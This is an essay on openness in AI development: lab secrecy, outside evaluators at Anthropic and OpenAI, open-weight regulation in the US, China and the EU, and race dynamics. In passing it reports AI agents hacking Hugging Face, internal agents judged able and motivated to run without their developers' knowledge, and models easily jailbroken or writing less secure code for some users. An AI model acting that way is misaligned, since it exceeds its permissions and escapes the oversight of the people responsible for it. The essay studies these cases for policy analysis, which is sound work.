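American laboratories have become more secretive about their methods. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind was holding back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months and asking staff to get more approvals before publishing. One researcher said they could not imagine the company publishing its 2017 paper on the Transformer now. Every large language model in this section, including those of Google's competitors, uses some version of that design. A six-month delay is about long enough to preserve a commercial lead, but it does little to protect the public from a technique that will be dangerous for years.

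OpenAI has found a way to publish research that reveals little about its methods. On 6 October 2026 it posted 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew the three because of a sign error. About 45 per cent of the manuscripts came with proofs that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project, which promotes such proofs. Mathematicians can check and use this work without knowing anything about the model. Other AI companies learn that such a model is possible, which may encourage them, but they learn very little about how to build one.

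In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November 2026, OpenAI disclosed information closer to a trade secret by showing the pretraining loss of its models over several years. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. OpenAI measured the loss on its own code, as it had for GPT-4. METR, a non-profit that evaluates leading AI models, calculated from this record that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than between 2022 and 2025.

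Outsiders could not have done that calculation from the GPT-4 report. Rivals can learn from the figures that much faster progress in pretraining is possible, so OpenAI gave up some competitive advantage by publishing them, though it also advertised its success. The figures do not include the methods behind the improvement.

### The redacted evidence

Two and a half weeks earlier, Anthropic had made a different choice about what to share. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. This matters for safety because AI that improves AI could improve models faster than people can test them. METR saw data on pretraining, computing, internal models and forecasts, and interviewed staff. It concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and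 October 2025, with a plausible range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI had probably caused most of the increase.

METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to disclose the existence of redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary on the assessment, regrets losing the analysis of what might slow the acceleration, which readers most needed to judge whether it would continue. Mowshowitz praises Anthropic for allowing the study at all, but supports a proposal for Congress to subpoena the evidence.

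Anthropic's stated reason for its redactions includes both safety and competition. If rivals work faster, Anthropic loses part of its lead and, in its view, the world has less time to prepare. An outsider can't tell which concern mattered more, because both would lead Anthropic to redact the same material. OpenAI had assumed in its charter that a company could publish less about its methods and more about safety. This works for a test of whether a model will help someone make a poison, but fails when the danger is the speed of the research itself, because the safety evidence then consists largely of trade secrets.

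A public report can mislead readers even without redactions. In August Anthropic published a report on its risks and gave METR a private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. The public report said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private one put the best estimate just below 2 and called it more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure might plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. The public wording was accurate, but "about 2" would have told readers more.

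The difference mattered because Anthropic had set a warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the mid-July models posed low catastrophic risks, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published its review, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models.

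### What outside evaluators can see and publish

The terms on which METR assessed Anthropic's models improved quickly. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 for a summary published on 1 September, it relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including 212 benchmark scores, a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. It could also query the model for ten working days. METR wrote the first draft of the summary, and Anthropic could then edit it.

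That month Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let evaluators work inside the company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people and some is commercially sensitive. Anthropic therefore said it would give evaluators deep access and let them publish evidence and conclusions. Six METR employees now have equipment, desks and internal tools at Anthropic, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) notes that Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require some redactions.

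Altman promised "employee-like access" on 12 September, after it became public that OpenAI's AI agents had attacked Hugging Face. Ten days later OpenAI published principles for outside assessors, which included time to fix problems before publication (Constantin (2026), *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). In November it named four organisations, each with a narrower task than Altman's phrase had suggested.

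| Company and evaluator | What the evaluator can see | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: METR | Internal tools and non-public research data | Its assessments, with any redactions Anthropic requires |
| OpenAI: Apollo Research | Selected models, training data, test results, monitoring systems and approved staff | Two reports, after OpenAI has had the chance to request redactions |
| OpenAI: METR | Saved versions, outputs and monitoring records from one large training run | Its findings, subject to redactions and delays |
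| OpenAI: Transluce | Internal tests for behaviour such as deception | Its view of how good those tests are |
| OpenAI: Goodfire | The inner workings of models in training | Selected findings, though it works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

The Apollo agreement is the clearest example of how these limits work. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine human control. Under the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI can ask for confidential evidence to be removed, but it can't do so merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a monitoring system had failed for a week,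 for example, Apollo would need OpenAI's confirmation or other evidence, such as the system's records, before reporting it. If OpenAI declined to confirm the failure, Apollo could disclose the refusal and explain how it weakened the conclusions.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that nobody in OpenAI's new AI safety programme could read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Employees who are not on an approved list can contact Apollo, but Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation, which will probably discourage those with the most awkward things to say. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects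 to deepen the relationships.

The pilots' short length also limits their results. Transluce's team has only six weeks, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. On 4 December 2026, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reported Apollo's statement that OpenAI had narrowed its project. Researchers at Nightingale thought Apollo might be unable to reach a definite answer.

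Evaluators now see much more than they did when GPT-4 came out. For a report in May, METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises its finding that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start running without their developers' knowledge, at least on a small scale. No company had an obvious commercial reason to want that published. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face told TechCrunch that, besides access, evaluators need expertise and tests that others can repeat.

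### Measuring how much companies disclose

The best-known systematic measure of AI companies' openness is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities. They score each company out of 100 on what it tells the public about its main model, including the data, computing, risks and uses. The average score rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, then fell to about 40 in December 2025. In the latest edition, IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing and what happened once people used their models.

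The fall partly reflects tougher questions and the addition of companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, so it doesn't prove that every developer became more secretive. The scores also combine very different kinds of openness. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* shows that OpenAI earned a point for naming the program that collects web pages for its training data and explaining how website owners can block it. This helps a newspaper keep its articles out of the data, but it doesn't help a scientist reproduce the model. DeepSeek can publish its weights and still score badly because it says little about its data. An index also can't count the papers that a laboratory has decided not to write.

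### When openness became expensive

Some AI developers have dropped commitments to openness when keeping them went against their interests. OpenAI had abandoned its commitment to publishing methods by 2023, and Meta had abandoned its commitment to open weights by 2026. Moonshot still publishes its best model but now wants large hosting companies to reach an agreement with it before they host the model. DeepSeek has the longest record of publishing both weights and methods, perhaps because it began with little revenue to protect.

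The evidence on safety findings is more encouraging. Anthropic let METR publish an unwelcome judgement about its August report roughly two weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading. But this was a mild test, because investors may have considered faster research good news. A harder test would be a finding that forced Anthropic to withdraw a profitable model.

Voluntary promises have worked best when they were specific and someone outside the company could report a breach. OpenAI's founding promise to encourage publication was too vague for anyone to say exactly when the company broke it. Altman's promise of employee-like access was specific, and Apollo had negotiated the right to describe the restrictions placed on it. OpenAI still broke that promise, but within about two months the public knew how far the programme fell short.

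## What governments now do about open AI models

AI developers could keep changing their minds about openness because no major government had told them what they may publish. In 2026, however, US and Chinese officials considered stopping some open releases. The European Union, which already had rules for open models, gained the power to fine developers who break them.

### American policy since 2025

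The White House's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, encouraged open models because start-ups could build on them without depending on one supplier, and companies and government agencies could use them with data too sensitive to send elsewhere. The plan also cited their "geostrategic value", since they might become global standards in some areas of business and research. It proposed easier access to computing for start-ups and academics, but left each developer to decide whether to publish its models. Özcan and colleagues point out in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that governments from Brussels to Beijing are promoting open AI while leaving its risks largely unaddressed.

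The White House wanted the world to build on American models, but a year later most of the strongest open ones were Chinese. In July 2026 some officials suggested that they were about to restrict Chinese open models in retaliation for alleged distillation of American ones, according to Tech Policy Press. Lawfare reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table", and that another idea was to make companies liable for hosting Chinese models. The technology companies wrote their open letter that month in response to these threats. As of late October, Amazon and Microsoft could still offer Chinese models to their customers, according to the Manhattan Institute.

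The administration has relied on voluntary promises from American developers. On 29 September 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026). Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. An auditor could usefully check how thoroughly OpenAI tests a model before publishing its weights. But the six companies don't include Moonshot, Z.ai or the other Chinese companies that make the strongest open models, and a voluntary accord can't stop a company that decides to publish anyway.

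### What approval before release would mean

Some members of Congress want binding powers over AI. In July 2026 two Republican representatives, Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, introduced the FRONTIER Act with Democratic support. The bill would create a system of audits, incident reports and risk assessments, with heavier duties for larger developers (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). That week other House members proposed an AI "kill switch" after OpenAI's agents had hacked another company (Baeza Garcia, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, 2026). In September Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

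By early December the three main proposals were a revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, none of which is law. Transformer compared them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). All three would create a Commerce Department regulator that could evaluate models and block dangerous ones, and would leave stronger state laws in place. Open weights would cause different problems for each of these bills and for the earlier "kill switch" bill.

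| Proposal | Main powers or duties | Difficulty with open weights |
|---|---|---|
| House "kill switch" bill | The government could shut down or restrict risky models | Copies on private computers would keep running |
| FRONTIER Act, as revised by Representative Lori Trahan | The regulator could block a dangerous model, but there would be no binding federal safety standards | A block would have to come before publication, with no fixed standard to apply |
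| Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act | Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model | Withdrawing approval would not remove the copies |
| SAFE AI Act (a discussion draft) | Government evaluators would work inside companies, and developers would be liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties | A developer might have to pay for what altered copies do |

The MONITOR Act matters most for open weights because it would require a decision before release, the only time when a refusal can work. A mistaken approval could also do more harm with an open model than with a hosted one. Suppose a wrongly approved model causes one unit of harm a month. If it runs on the company's servers, and the regulator notices the mistake and withdraws approval after two months, the total is 2 units. If people have downloaded the weights, the harm may continue until they move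 on to something better. If that takes two years, the total is 24 units. To keep the expected harm the same, the regulator could make only a twelfth as many mistakes with open models.

The regulator would therefore have to refuse some open models that it would approve as hosted services. It could test a hosted model with its filters in place, but anyone can remove an open model's filters, so it should test a version that experts have retrained to be as dangerous as possible, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

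Congress would also have to decide who needs approval when someone alters a published model. If every altered version counted as a new release, thousands of hobbyists and researchers would have to apply. If none did, a developer could publish a safe model and leave someone else to add the dangerous abilities. A sensible rule might exempt small changes and require approval when someone adds a lot of training, or trains the model specifically for hacking or dangerous biology.

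Delay harms the public less than it seems to, but it is a serious problem for American developers. On 1 December, Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, trailed the leading closed models by 175 days. If a review had held it back for another three months, it would have trailed by about 265 days at release, while Moonshot would not have had to wait for the same regulator.

State laws restrict releases much less. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the laws of California, New York and Illinois, which focus on transparency, safety plans and incident reports. These rules should make it harder for a company to publish a dangerous model without considering the danger, but they mostly leave the decision to the company.

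### China's export catalogue

China's government has supported open models while preparing to control them. *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), from the American think tank CNAS, recounts that in July 2026 President Xi Jinping told a conference to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source". In the same speech he called for laws, monitoring and emergency systems to keep AI secure. Earlier that month, Reuters reported that the commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss ways to limit foreign access to their most advanced models, including a ban on public release.

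The proposal that followed on 16 October was much milder. *Announcement No. 48* (2026), issued by China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM) and science ministry, would add 40 technologies, 23 of them concerning AI, to the country's catalogue of exports that are banned or need a licence. Xinhua reported two examples from the commerce ministry's spokesman: exports of AI that generates and mutates malicious code would be banned, and exports of AI that helps find software flaws would need a licence. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the ban would also cover the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data.

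The biggest models would need a licence. Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026), which goes through the draft's annex, lists three criteria, any one of which would make a licence necessary: training that took at least 10²⁶ operations, at least two trillion weights, or a place in the world's top ten on mainstream public tests at the time of export. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which is over the second limit, but it would be exempt because the draft excludes technology already made public through open-source releases or academic papers.

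A new open release would still need a licence, but the licence would be granted automatically. The treatment of a restricted model depends on how it leaves the country.

| How a restricted model reaches foreigners | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Through an API, a website, an app or other online software | Outside the controls on model exports |
| As a lightweight version that runs on the user's device | Outside the controls on model exports |
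| As a new open-source release | Automatic licence |
| On the company's own cloud servers abroad | Automatic licence possible |
| Installed locally abroad in other ways | Ordinary licence |

The exemption for online services makes sense if Beijing mainly wants to keep the technology under Chinese control, because foreigners who use a hosted model never receive the weights. It makes less sense as a way to prevent misuse, since a foreign criminal can also do harm with a hosted model. The automatic licence for open releases is harder to explain by either aim. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters report, says the ministry wants to stop people misusing systems that write malicious software on their own. Yet a general model with strong hacking skills could be released to everyone under an automatic licence, while installing the same model privately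 for one foreign bank would require an ordinary licence.

The thresholds are also poor measures of danger. A model can reach the top ten on public tests because it writes good essays, while a small model built for hacking might meet none of the three conditions, though it might fall under the separate entry for finding software flaws. The ministry's spokesman promised in its published answers to remove technologies from the list once they are no longer advanced.

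One part of the plan already applies. Since 16 October companies have had to register before exporting anything on the list, giving details of the technology, its recipient, its destination and its expected price. These requirements suit a sale to one foreign customer better than a file that anyone can download, but developers can still register an open release. Token Runner reports that on 23 October the Chinese developer MiniMax told the Hong Kong stock exchange it had registered the open-source release of some of its models.

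The consultation closed on 15 November. By early December there was no sign of a final catalogue, and companies must keep registering until one takes effect. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) argues that Beijing is not stopping the flow of open models but is making clear that it can. That seems right. The rule resembles the American one for encryption code since 2000, which lets programmers publish if they notify the government. It requires little of developers today, but the ministry will learn of each release in advance and could block releases just by no longer granting licences automatically.

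### What open models escape in Europe

The EU's AI Act does not require developers to get permission to publish a model's weights. Developers of general-purpose models must normally keep technical documentation for regulators, give companies that build on the model the information they need, and, if they are outside the EU, appoint a representative inside it. Developers of open models are exempt from these three duties, but they must still have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data.

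The Act's exemption applies only if a model has a free and open-source licence that lets people use, change and redistribute it, and if its weights and information about its design are public. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 rule out licences that forbid commercial use or require large users to get separate permission. Kimi K3 would probably not qualify, because its licence requires big hosting companies to have an agreement with Moonshot. DeepSeek's R1 uses the MIT licence, which has no such restrictions.

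The exemption also ends when a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then test the model (including by attacking it), reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Once the weights are public, protecting them from theft is pointless, and reporting incidents is difficult because strangers run the copies. Testing is the useful duty for open models, provided the developer does it before publication.

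Efficient training can keep a strong model under the limit. A common estimate of the computing used is six operations for each active weight and each token of training text. DeepSeek's V3, the model from which the company made R1, uses 37 billion of its weights at a time and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

That is about a third of the threshold. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk if it is capable enough, and it will need to do so more often as capable models take less compute to train.

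Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and restrict a model's access to the European market (The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models*, August 2026). A fine can make a developer more careful with its next release, but it doesn't remove the weights people already have. Özcan and colleagues therefore think current rules are not equipped for open models.

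### Are weights speech?

If the US government blocked a developer from releasing a model's weights, the developer could argue that the First Amendment protects the weights as speech. Daniel Bernstein's encryption case ended without a binding ruling on whether computer code is protected speech, and the law on weights is even less settled.

The best argument against First Amendment protection for model weights is that they work mainly as instructions for a machine, whereas programmers use source code to express ideas to each other (Rozenshtein, 2024, *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*). Another essay in Lawfare replies that language models are a special case because they are made from human expression and model it. On that view, the weights are themselves "pure speech", and the government could restrict them only for a compelling reason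 and by the narrowest means. *AI + 1A* (Barthold, 2026) argues for protecting the models' outputs because Americans have a right to receive ideas from any source, and because developers make expressive choices when they select training data and design safeguards.

Rozenshtein is more convincing about the file itself. Nobody learns an idea by reading a trillion numbers, and a machine isn't speech just because it can produce speech. But a restriction on weights can still be aimed at speech. If officials banned a Chinese model because it repeats Beijing's opinions, they would be choosing which opinions Americans may hear. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that required people to ask the post office for foreign communist propaganda before it would deliver it. The court upheld the law against TikTok in 2025, largely because the app could send Americans' data to China, but a model running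 on an American hospital's own computers need not send data anywhere.

A rule based on what a model can do, such as break into networks, would be much easier to defend in court. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* argues that weights have some connection with free speech but that safety laws can survive. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, also think that weights probably lack protection, but they classify a restriction on open release as a prior restraint, an official ban before publication, which American courts view with particular suspicion.

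Congress need not wait for the courts to decide whether model weights are speech. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system either way. The Supreme Court has long required such protections in film censorship, where censors must decide quickly, go to court themselves and accept a prompt ruling by a judge. The encryption rules lacked them, which is partly why Bernstein won his early rulings. Adding them to the MONITOR Act would make license refusals easier to defend. Even then, the evidence that a model is dangerous may itself be too dangerous to show in open court, as the government claimed about the hydrogen bomb.

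### Where export controls can bite

American export controls generally do not cover publicly available information. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that controlled exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models but exempted published weights. *The open weight paradox*, a forum post, compares this to restricting access to a factory "while the blueprints are posted online". The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule before companies had to comply.

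Removing the exemption would achieve little for weights that are already public, because a licence requirement can't make a foreign army delete a file. The Export Control Reform Act, the main American law in this area, also directs officials to consider whether other countries are developing the same technology. Cremean (2026) describes the balance the law has to strike, since foreign rivals can use American AI for their armed forces but overzealous controls also do damage. For an American model weaker than Kimi K3.1 Pro, the balance is clearly against control, because a foreign buyer would download the Chinese model instead.

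Khawam (2026) concludes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work, but only if they are applied at the right points. The most obvious point is just before publication, when the US government could treat posting new weights online as an export and require a licence for it, as it once did with encryption. An article in Just Security, an American legal publication, objects that developers would then have to check who their users are, which would end open access. Export controls would also do little about misuse by people inside the United States.

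A second point of control is the hardware, since most people use a model as large as Kimi K3 through a hosting company. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that companies providing access are often best placed to detect and stop abuse. Governments could require hosting companies to check customers who want to do risky work, much as Anthropic does. This would catch careless criminals and leave hospitals and universities free to run their own copies. But a state or a well-funded gang could still buy or rent the chips, and people can run smaller models without a hosting company.

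Controls on hosted models are easier to enforce, but the government has used them clumsily. The June order required a licence for any foreigner to use Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Khawam explains that Anthropic disabled the models for everyone, including Americans, because it could not verify every user's nationality in real time. An order like this pushes customers towards open models because nobody can switch those off.

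### A ban, a safe harbour or a licence

Supporters of a ban on Chinese models can point to weaknesses in them. The Manhattan Institute cites tests in which they were far easier than American models to hijack or jailbreak, and reports that several write less secure code for some users than for others. Another argument supports keeping the most powerful weights private wherever they come from. Mowshowitz, in *The Once And Future Fable #5*, argues that defenders need a better model than attackers have, and need it first, because if both start with the same one, attackers can do a lot of damage before defenders finish fixing their systems.

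But criminals would ignore a ban on Chinese models. They could download the weights abroad, while law-abiding American companies would lose a cheap tool that some use to repair software. A ban on publishing American weights would hold back only American developers, and Just Security expects it would send universities, start-ups and foreign governments to Chinese models. A narrower rule could keep Chinese models out of power stations and government offices, which do obey such rules. That would deal with the insecure code while still letting students and small firms use the models.

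The Manhattan Institute proposes that Congress create a safe harbour, a legal provision that protects companies from penalties if they meet certain conditions. American AI companies want to cooperate against theft and distillation, but antitrust law limits how competitors may work together. The safe harbour would let them cooperate if they published capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after independent evaluators had checked the risks. The schedule would let developers plan to build on American models.

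This is a clever trade, since each side gets something it has asked for, but it would be hard to produce models that are both safe to publish and good enough to win developers back from Chinese ones. An American release would have to compete with Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose hacking ability matches that of Claude Mythos 5, and an honest evaluator might reject a model like that. If companies published only clearly safe models, developers would probably stay with the Chinese ones. The schedule would also put pressure on evaluators to approve models, because each refusal would leave a company in breach of its promise or force Congress to excuse it.

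Licensing avoids that pressure because it promises nobody a release. It also addresses the unilateralist's curse within one country, since the most optimistic developer no longer decides for everyone. The blog post *Responsibility follows control* favours layers of rules like those for cars, where manufacturers certify their vehicles, drivers pass a test and bars can lose their licences. It would let the government block a model's release, but only rarely. That is sensible for most models. A regulator could set a high threshold for danger and let models below it through without review.

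An American licence can't bind Moonshot or Z.ai, which is its main weakness. China's draft catalogue could, if Beijing used its automatic licences to refuse dangerous models instead of just counting them. Together the two countries could then review nearly all the strongest open models before release. They would need to measure danger in similar ways. CNAS warns that without reliable tests, some judgements will be wrong and a model that passes will spread worldwide. In September 2026 the two governments set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to AsiaOne. They have not agreed on a common test for open weights, so if an American regulator refused a model, a Chinese equivalent could be online within months.

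## Does openness spread power or speed up a race?

People would disagree about openness even if nobody could misuse an open model, because openness also affects who controls AI and how carefully they develop it. Some think publication helps rivals catch up, leaving the leading developer no time for caution. Others think a developer with a long lead is the greater danger.

### Open about what?

*Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (Bostrom, 2016), published in *Global Policy* in 2017, is the best-known analysis of this disagreement. Nick Bostrom, who helped develop the idea of the unilateralist's curse, considered superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He distinguished the control problem, which is how to make such a system do what its designers intend, from the political problem, which is how to ensure that whoever controls it uses it for the common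 good.

Bostrom favoured almost any kind of openness in the short term, because software costs very little to copy and more people could benefit from it. His long-term judgement depended on what a developer shares.

| What a developer shares | Effect Bostrom expects | His judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Science and source code | Rivals catch up and the race becomes closer | Good early on, probably harmful near superintelligence |
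| Data | Much the same, with added privacy problems | Similar to code |
| Safety methods | Others can use them, and outsiders can improve them | Good, if they reveal little else |
| Capabilities and forecasts | Society can prepare, but rivals may race harder | Mixed |
| Goals and governance | Rivals who like the goals have less to fear from losing | Good |

In *Clopen AI*, Krakovna (2016) reads Bostrom as favouring openness about strategy more than about technical details. She suggests that developers could compromise on source code by publishing the part that defines the AI's goals and withholding the part that works out how to achieve them.

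Bostrom thought a project might start open and become closed later, since its early results would spread anyway before they became dangerous. OpenAI did roughly this. But people can't rely on a company's promise to share the benefits of AI if the company can withdraw the promise just before the benefits arrive.

### Spending a lead on safety

If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them will be close to the front of the race. Bostrom worried that some safety work might be possible only once a system was nearly finished, and he imagined a case in which that work took six months.

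Suppose a new system has a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster, and each month of safety work before launch lowers that chance by 5 percentage points. The nearest rival will do no safety work and launch as soon as it catches up.

| Leader's head start | Chance of disaster if it launches just before the rival catches up | Chance of disaster if it insists on six months of safety work |
|---|---|---|
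| 6 months | 0% | 0% |
| 4 months | 10% | 30% |
| 2 months | 20% | 30% |
| None | 30% | 30% |

A developer with a two-month lead should launch after two months even if it cares only about safety, because its rival's system would be more dangerous than its own. If publishing its methods cuts its lead from six months to two, the chance of disaster rises from zero to 20 per cent, even though its staff are just as careful. A close race also discourages safeguards that make a system less effective. Bostrom gives the example of a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. Only a developer with a large lead could use the safe AI without being overtaken.

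The result depends heavily on whether the rival would also do six months of safety work. If it would, the leader could finish its own and still launch first. Bostrom expected that a large enough group of competitors would include at least one willing to skip the work.

Recent economic models support parts of this argument. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites work by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues showing that an industry with fixed resources puts more of them into speed when it is more fragmented. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that choose how fast to advance while safety research improves at a steady rate. If either firm gets ahead of the safety research, both risk a disaster. The firms race forever when the risk is low, but not when it is high. Slowing down together is harder if they can temporarily hide new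 capabilities from each other.

This last result favours openness about capabilities, but in an earlier model that Bostrom cited, such openness made the race more dangerous. In the earlier model, teams choose their level of caution once, so a team that learns it is behind can only gamble. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms respond to each other over time, which seems closer to how AI companies behave. Knowing the size of its lead can also help a leader acting alone. If the leader in the example can't tell whether it is two or six months ahead, and both are equally likely, its safest choice is to work for six months, with a 15 per cent chance of disaster. If it knows its lead, the average chance falls to 10 per cent.

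Experimental evidence is weaker. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of people chose repeatedly between safe moves of one step and unsafe moves of 1.5 steps. Unsafe moves paid more but increased the player's own risk of a setback, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. Players took about as many risks when the maximum was 90 per cent as when it was 60, contrary to the researchers' prediction. In further analysis, players were more likely to choose an unsafe move after their opponent had, and those behind took more risks than those ahead. The effect of being ahead was statistically significant in one version of the full analysis but not in another. The setback also hurt only the player who took the risk, while an AI disaster would hurt everyone.

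In the experiment, people who were behind were more reckless than those who were ahead. If this pattern is real, publication makes the leader less cautious by shrinking its lead, but it also makes the followers less reckless by helping them catch up.

AI companies sometimes use a lead for safety. Anthropic held back its first Mythos-class models for several months, and OpenAI stopped parts of its training for two weeks after its models hacked Hugging Face in July 2026. But many people who work at AI companies don't expect the companies to slow down enough on their own. On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading laboratories published a petition asking the US government to help develop ways to "deliberately pace" AI development, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Willison (2026) reports 1,324 signatures.

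### Present and future people

Bostrom's verdict also depends on whose welfare counts. Almost 1 per cent of the world's population dies each year. If superintelligence could prevent most of those deaths, people who give priority to those now alive have a strong reason to want it soon. They also have a reason to want a close race, which makes one small group less likely to keep all the benefits. Bostrom points out that for any one person, getting some share of an enormously rich future matters far more than how large that share is.

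Someone who gives future generations equal weight will care much more about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss. A few years' delay matters little compared with losing everything that might come afterwards. Bostrom concluded that, on this view, the harm from a closer race probably outweighs the political benefits.

The two views disagree less often than this suggests, because extinction would also kill everyone now alive. A year's delay that causes the deaths of 1 per cent of the population is still worthwhile for present people if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than 1 percentage point. In the race example, six months of safety work lowers the risk of disaster by 30 percentage points, so both views would favour that work if the disaster were extinction. The views disagree when the safety gain is very small, or when secrecy would leave most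 living people with nothing.

### Control by a few as the danger

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research group fast.ai, took the opposing view in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He argued that if the best models are available only to groups that can afford to train them or manage to steal them, those groups could become more powerful than any state.

Konwinski (2026) makes the best recent version of this argument in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*. He accepts that advanced AI could enable cyberattacks and biological weapons, but objects that a handful of companies now decide who can work on the most advanced systems and what research they may do. His example is a policy that let Anthropic quietly worsen its model's answers when a user seemed to be training a competing AI. Anthropic reversed the policy after criticism, but Konwinski objected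 that the company had assumed the decision was its to make. He thinks good intentions are no substitute for a system of government.

Mark Zuckerberg went further in August 2026, in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*. He argued that people have conflicting values, so no single superintelligence could be good for everyone, and safety has to come from a balance of power. He thought that someone with the only superintelligent lawyer could win cases they deserved to lose, but that courts would be fairer than they are now if everyone had one.

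But someone with more chips could run a thousand such lawyers. Zuckerberg uses the same point to argue that criminals would not gain an advantage. He expects the police and armed forces to have more computing power and so get more intelligence out of the same models. By that reasoning, a rich company would keep its advantage over its customers even if both had the same weights.

Zuckerberg also expects many AI systems to keep each other in check. Bostrom had doubted this, because openness encourages developers to reuse code, and systems built from the same code may share the same flaw. He added that competition among modern humans did little to protect the other human species alive at the time.

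A company planning to seize power would presumably use its best unreleased model, so publishing a weaker one would do little to stop it. *AI-enabled power grabs*, from the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, suggests monitoring how AI companies use their own systems and restricting access to versions that obey any instruction. These measures apply directly to the leading company and don't require anyone to publish weights.

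In the race example, publication raised the chance of disaster by 20 percentage points. If one group seizing power would be just as bad, publication would be better only if it lowered the chance of a seizure by about 20 points or more. Nobody has good estimates of how much publication would change either risk.

### What scarce chips change

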